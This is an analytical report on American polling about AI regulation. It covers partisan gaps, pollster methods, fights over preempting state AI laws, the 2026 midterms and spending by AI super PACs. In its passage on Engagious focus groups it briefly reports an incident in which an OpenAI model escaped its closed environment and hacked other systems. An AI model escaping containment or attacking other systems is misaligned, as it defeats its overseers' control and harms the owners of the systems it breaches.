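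The Annenberg Public Policy Center has the most reliable sample, a probability-based panel of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July 2026. It asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, without describing any danger or proposal. Eighty percent of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said "too little." If the survey's design effect holds within each party, the margin of error on that 22-point gap is about 7 points, so the parties almost certainly differ substantially. The Republican figure is only just far enough above 50% to establish a majority, and the spring wave's 53% was not.

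Yet few of the remaining Republicans wanted less regulation. Only 9% said the government had done too much, and 31% thought it had done about the right amount. Some of the gap may again be a reaction to the Trump administration.

The partisan gap can disappear when the question describes a specific rule. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefs respondents on a proposal and shows them arguments for and against it, reviewed by experts on each side, before asking whether they support it. Its report *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats favoured requiring AI programs to pass a government test before being used for decisions such as hiring or lending. Overall support was 79%, close to the 81% found in 2024.

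In the full questionnaire, Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the most popular opposing argument was that federal bureaucrats would gain excessive power and could insert their own bias. It convinced 73% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats. Majorities still wanted the tests, even though the questionnaire challenged their support more than AIPI's one-sided statement about losing control did.

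This survey also has weaknesses. Its 1,202 respondents came from opt-in panels, including Cint, AIPI's supplier. In the first pair of arguments, 83% found the case for testing convincing and 60% found the case against it convincing, so at least 43% must have accepted both. They may have been open-minded or they may have been bogus respondents, most of whom pass common quality checks (Pew Research Center, 2026). The final question made people choose between favouring and opposing the proposal, and 79% favoured it. Just before that, 70% had rated it above the midpoint on a scale of 0 to 10. Testing a hiring program for bias also differs from controlling a system that could help someone build a weapon.

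Majorities also shrink when a question mentions a serious drawback of regulation. In a March 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters by the pollster Scott Rasmussen, 43% saw limited regulation as the bigger risk, while 33% worried more that strict regulation might let a country like China get ahead in AI (Napolitan News Service, 2026). Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to choose limited regulation as the bigger risk (48% to 42%), but neither group reached a majority.

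### Whether the parties are moving apart

Earlier research found a clearer partisan divide. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed surveys from North America and Europe and concluded that American Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support regulating AI. In a January 2023 Monmouth University poll, for example, 55% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans favoured an agency for AI like the one that approves drugs. AIPI's own July 2023 poll found a wider gap on a similar proposal, 71% to 41%.

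Those figures do not show that the gap has been growing. Dreksler and colleagues list whether attitudes to AI will become more polarised as an open question. If anything, the gap on regulation seems to have narrowed since 2023. AIPI's June 2026 question about drug-style review produced a 12-point gap, though it offered a different alternative. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) also reports that support for regulation rose more among Republican local officials, from 43% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, than among Democratic ones, from 75% to 84%. But the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence of convergence.

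Republicans and Democrats have also converged in their concern about AI, but by moving in opposite directions. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, used Pew's probability-based panel and found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Since 2023, the Republican share had fallen by 9 points and the Democratic share had risen by 5. If both trends continue, the parties will diverge again, with Democrats more concerned than Republicans.

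Republicans and Democrats already disagree about who can be trusted. Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Companies' reputations are also dividing by party. In a poll covered by The Washington Times (2026), OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026.

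Naming politicians produces a much larger divide. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the survey's eight issues. AI is less partisan than immigration or inflation, but most voters already prefer their own party's leader on it.

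### What persuaded conservatives

Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, ran focus groups with conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), conservatives were "grudgingly willing" to accept regulation but preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. The measures included a kill switch, government testing, incident reports and tighter export controls on chips. Participants supported these measures whether or not they feared a future catastrophe.

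This fits the surveys, in which Republicans were less supportive of regulation in general than of a test they had read about. It may also help explain why only 36% of California's Republicans wanted a new state office but 70% wanted developers to be able to shut their models down in an emergency.

In the first round, the script cited warnings about catastrophic risk from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real event, the "Hugging Face" incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment and hacked others. The firm reports a sizable persuasive effect, but it also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not account for all of that effect.

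The summary does not list a client, a funder or the number of participants. It sets out a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", so its purpose is clear enough. Engagious also tested an opposing script and judged its arguments weak, but AI companies might have written a stronger one.

### When a poll is built to persuade

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank generally wary of regulating technology, has made the harshest case against this kind of polling. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) called a survey report by Blue Rose Research, a firm that advises Democrats, "a campaign tool wearing a white lab coat". It objected to the report's false choices, emotive language and selective headlines, and most of all to its ending, which ranks messages by how many voters they win for Democrats.

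Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) finds much of the same bipartisan agreement. In one question, respondents chose between help for workers and incentives for technology companies, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Help for workers won by 58% to 20%, and half of Trump voters chose it. The report ends with an experiment on more than 1,000 videos, and its sample advertisement claims that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis.

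Other charges are weaker. ITIF accuses Blue Rose of telling respondents that the economy is rigged and then treating the 64% who agreed as confirmation. But the question offered the opposite view as an alternative, did not mention AI, and was asked three months before Blue Rose's questions on AI policy. ITIF also says that the report buried the finding that 44% of Americans were optimistic about AI and 41% pessimistic, but this finding is on the same slide as the more alarming one that supposedly displaced it. ITIF leaves out a third result on that slide, which is that 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society. Blue Rose does not seem to have replied publicly.

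Part of the criticism applies to AIPI. Its July 2024 survey asked Californians whether they would be more likely to vote for a representative who supported SB 1047, a question of obvious interest to representatives. Of those surveyed, 38% said more likely, 16% said less likely, and 47% said it would make no difference. In early August AIPI asked about detailed amendments proposed by the AI company Anthropic, such as whether companies could redact parts of their published safety plans. Few respondents can have had a view on that beforehand. Colson nevertheless described the results as an "undeniable public mandate" for the unamended bill.

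The evidence does not support the more serious charge that the poll exists to help one party win. AIPI wants support from both parties, and its questions usually include an argument against the policy, though sometimes a weak one. It also let an opponent help write a poll and published the results, including the less favorable ones.

A pollster's stake in the outcome doesn't settle whether its poll is sound. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), which had campaigned to preserve states' power to regulate AI, tried to word its survey neutrally, and several respondents complained that it was biased in favour of the industry. ITIF uses party breakdowns too. A month before it attacked Blue Rose, it received Morning Consult's poll memo *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), which reported that 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans wanted a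 human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

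## What the polls have changed in US policy

In its 2026 fundraising appeal, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) wrote that very few people in or around Congress were discussing superintelligence or loss of control at the start of 2025. It said more than 30 members from both parties had since engaged with these subjects in public without dismissing them, and it claimed "substantial credit for a sizable portion of this shift".

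The shift is plausible, though AIPI does not name the 30 members, who make up about 6% of Congress. AIPI's role in it is harder to check. Its one example of a turning point is a hearing where its president, Mark Beall, testified about loss of control, and that has little to do with polling. AIPI says only that it delivered the polls to senior policymakers in both parties and that they were "well received". It does not identify any lawmaker who took a position because of a poll.

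Members of Congress had reasons besides the polls to take an interest in AI safety. AI models improved quickly over the same period, and the heads of the companies building them were warning about catastrophe. AIPI's sister organisation was also inviting members to dinners, so any lawmakers the network persuaded may have been swayed by those conversations rather than by the polls. To isolate the polls' effect, AIPI would need to compare offices that saw them with similar offices that did not.

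There is much stronger evidence that the polls reach the press and other campaigners. National outlets have reported them since 2023, often with results broken down by party. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a digest of dozens of surveys, includes five from AIPI and warns that any lawmaker aligned with the industry is "on the wrong side of public opinion". But the results become less precise when others repeat them. Public Citizen concludes that voters in both parties overwhelmingly oppose AI's development, whereas one of the AIPI polls on its list found that most voters in both parties favoured developing AI carefully. A progressive group's call for a "crackdown" may also do little to reassure a Republican office.

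### The fight over state AI laws

Preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules, is a better test of influence because Congress voted on it. On May 22, 2025, the House narrowly passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. A week later, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and the polling firm Echelon Insights released a survey of 1,022 voters, hoping to persuade the Senate to remove the ban.

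According to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), 59% of voters opposed the provision. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%, a clear lead but not quite the majority in each party that the title suggests. The survey also found that 78% of Republicans agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", 28 points more than opposed the provision itself, but that statement included no argument for a single national rule. Much of the survey was about protecting children online, so it provides little evidence about support for rules on catastrophic risk.

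On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The timing is consistent with the poll having helped, and the poll may have reassured some Republicans. But Republican governors and state attorneys general had also objected to losing control of their own laws, and Common Sense Media had led a coalition of 77 organisations against the ban. The margin also overstates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, the ban's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn failed.

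By November, Republican leaders were looking for another bill to carry the measure, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, and YouGov polled people on attaching it to the annual defence bill. According to Public Citizen, 57% opposed this and 19% favoured it. Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%, with about a third taking neither side.

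That attempt failed too, and in December Trump issued an executive order directing his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal money from them, according to *As the US Midterms Approach* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). Public opinion had hardly changed since the summer, so it cannot explain why preemption failed twice in Congress and then went ahead by order. One difference is that a second-term president does not have to face the voters again.

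The survey most relevant to Republicans in Congress came from the Institute for Family Studies. For *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people, with large samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. In an experiment, each respondent heard about a candidate with one position on AI. The candidate's party, Democratic or Republican, and the position were both assigned at random. Respondents then said whether what they heard made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate.

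In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates who backed preemption lost support, even among Republican-leaning voters. They did not lose support elsewhere, and Republicans in the national sample were close to neutral. Toscano and Stone advise taking people's reports about changing their vote "with a grain of salt", and the question isolated AI from everything else in a campaign. Still, the experiment is more directly relevant to a Republican who fears a primary challenge than a poll showing a national majority. It was published in January 2026, too late to have affected either defeat in Congress.

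AIPI's own results on preemption varied between polls. In its June 2026 survey, only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, and AIPI called preemption the weakest proposal it had tested. But AIPI's *Generic Toplines* (2026) reports that about twice as many people sided against the states in a January poll that offered fewer options and covered competitive House districts.

| Position chosen | Alternatives offered | All | Democrats | Republicans |
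|---|---|---|---|---|
| States should not regulate AI (June) | States set their own rules; states regulate until Congress acts | 16% | 16% | 20% |
| States should not regulate AI (January) | States set their own rules | 33% | 29% | 41% |
| Only the federal government regulates, and its law overrides state laws (January) | States set their own rules even if the federal government also regulates | 37% | 32% | 45% |

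The choice of options probably explains most of the difference between the January and June results, although the January sample covered ten districts and the June sample covered the whole country. In June, half of voters chose the middle option, under which states may regulate "until Congress passes federal legislation". Only 20% wanted states to set their own rules without that condition. A lawmaker offering federal safety rules in exchange for preemption could therefore also cite the June survey. In January, Republicans slightly preferred a federal law that overrides state laws, by 45% to 42%.

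Congress has been discussing an exchange of this kind. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan produced a draft that would preempt state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general ban on state AI laws, and the legal dispute over what the president can do without Congress continues. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested each federal move since the December 2025 order, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to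 survive the change of Congress in January, though Congress may add a federal standard.

### Popular measures that failed

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, even though supporters had outnumbered opponents in every poll on the bill except the Chamber of Commerce's. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. Polls could not settle that objection, since few voters have a view on whether the cost of training a model is a good measure of its danger. The veto was also unlikely to hurt him much politically, because nearly half of the Californians in AIPI's July survey had said that a representative's support for the bill would not affect their vote.

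A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. It drew on the work of an expert group he convened after the veto. Public support may have helped keep the issue on the agenda, but the process was closer to the expert lawmaking Leicht recommends than to following a poll.

The federal government also stopped short of what AIPI's respondents wanted. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The arrangement is voluntary, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the administration has since completed the framework for it (CBS News,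 *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). AIPI's June survey, which began eight days after the signing, found majorities of both parties in favour of required review. (One of AIPI's other questions still told respondents that officials "are considering" an order.)

The June survey came too late to influence the order, but earlier ones might have. In AIPI's January poll, 77% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans supported a bill requiring safety tests before release, and the order moved the administration towards that position. A more immediate cause is probably Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic restricted it to selected organisations in April. The order also dealt with cybersecurity, which is easier to explain by Mythos than by polling.

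### Salience

Politicians can safely disappoint a majority on an issue that doesn't decide how its members vote. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between May 29 and June 3, 2026, about 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

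A quarter of all voters expected AI to cause human extinction but did not rank it among their top two priorities. About 2% expected extinction and did rank AI in their top two, which is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among all voters, about 6% ranked AI that highly, so people who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than voters as a whole to treat it as a priority. Most of that 6% must have been worried about something else, perhaps jobs or data centers.

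An issue can rank third and still affect a vote, so "don't care" is too strong. Some respondents may have called extinction likely without meaning it very seriously. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares it to abortion, where polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular but did not reveal how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it.

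AIPI's questions about candidates leave out the party and the positions on issues such as taxes and abortion that a candidate would have in a real election. In a January 2024 poll listed by Public Citizen, 76% of voters, including 71% of Republicans, preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI.

### The 2026 midterms

Early in 2026, the AI Policy Institute polled 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races. As in its national survey, large majorities preferred guardrails to no regulation. In the House districts, 85% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans chose guardrails, so neither party stood to gain much by supporting them unless the other opposed them. The House poll did not ask how AI ranked against other issues.

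In November the Democrats won both chambers, but Smith writes that AI was "rarely the headline issue" of the campaign, as one would expect from The Argument's figures. Ohio, one of AIPI's eight states, elected the Democrat Sherrod Brown to the Senate despite $64 million of opposing spending by the technology industry. But that money came from cryptocurrency interests, as White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, so Brown's victory is weak evidence about AI as an election issue.

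AI companies and their investors spent heavily elsewhere, mostly through two rival networks of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Both networks have a separate arm for each party, so the industry, like the safety campaigners, does not want AI to become one party's issue.

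The largest contest between Public First and Leading the Future was a Democratic primary in New York City. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The spending against Bores may have hurt him, but the result is little evidence of whether voters wanted the policy.

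Both networks became cautious after the primaries. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated a few days before the election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance and industry observers told him that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. If they are right, public opinion did change donors' behaviour, but anger about data centers and jobs seems to have influenced them more than polls about safety tests.

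Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other candidate in a competitive general election. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost, which suggests that a bad year for Republicans mattered more than their views on AI.

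On the same night, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These votes show that some AI issues can move people, but opposing a data center doesn't mean supporting AI safety rules. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reported that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Requiring companies to test their models would fix none of these problems, and keeping a data center out of one town doesn't affect how a company tests a model that it trains in another. Many voters in AIPI's June survey would have banned local data centers even if they came with safety guardrails.

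### How party leaders talk about AI risk

Trump's language on AI changed during the autumn. In September he dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a "hoax"*, 2026). By early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

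AIPI also uses "guardrails" to describe the mandatory standards that most Republicans in its June survey preferred to no regulation. Trump has accepted the word but not mandatory standards. This resembles the "pseudo-consensus" that Jacobson and colleagues found in state legislatures. No public evidence connects the change to polling.

Democratic leaders took longer to define a position. In March, Sanders and Schneier complained that few leaders in either party had taken a strong stand, and argued that Trump's order against state AI laws had given Democrats something to campaign against. But members of Congress were already dividing by party. In Mathur's June classification for NOTUS, most Republicans appeared positive about AI and most Democrats critical. Voters differ less. In AIPI's survey that month, among both Republicans and Democrats, more were concerned about AI than excited by it.

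Officials therefore seem more partisan than voters in their general attitude to AI. Mathur's count covers a single moment, so it is unclear whether they are becoming more partisan. They still cross party lines on particular measures. The Republican Chuck Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and by September lawmakers were more broadly willing to regulate AI development, according to *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026). Preemption has also divided Republicans among themselves more than it has divided the parties. That could change in January, when Democrats take control of Congress and will need Trump's signature on any safety bill. If he vetoes one, Republicans in Congress will have to choose between their president and a policy that most of their voters say they support.
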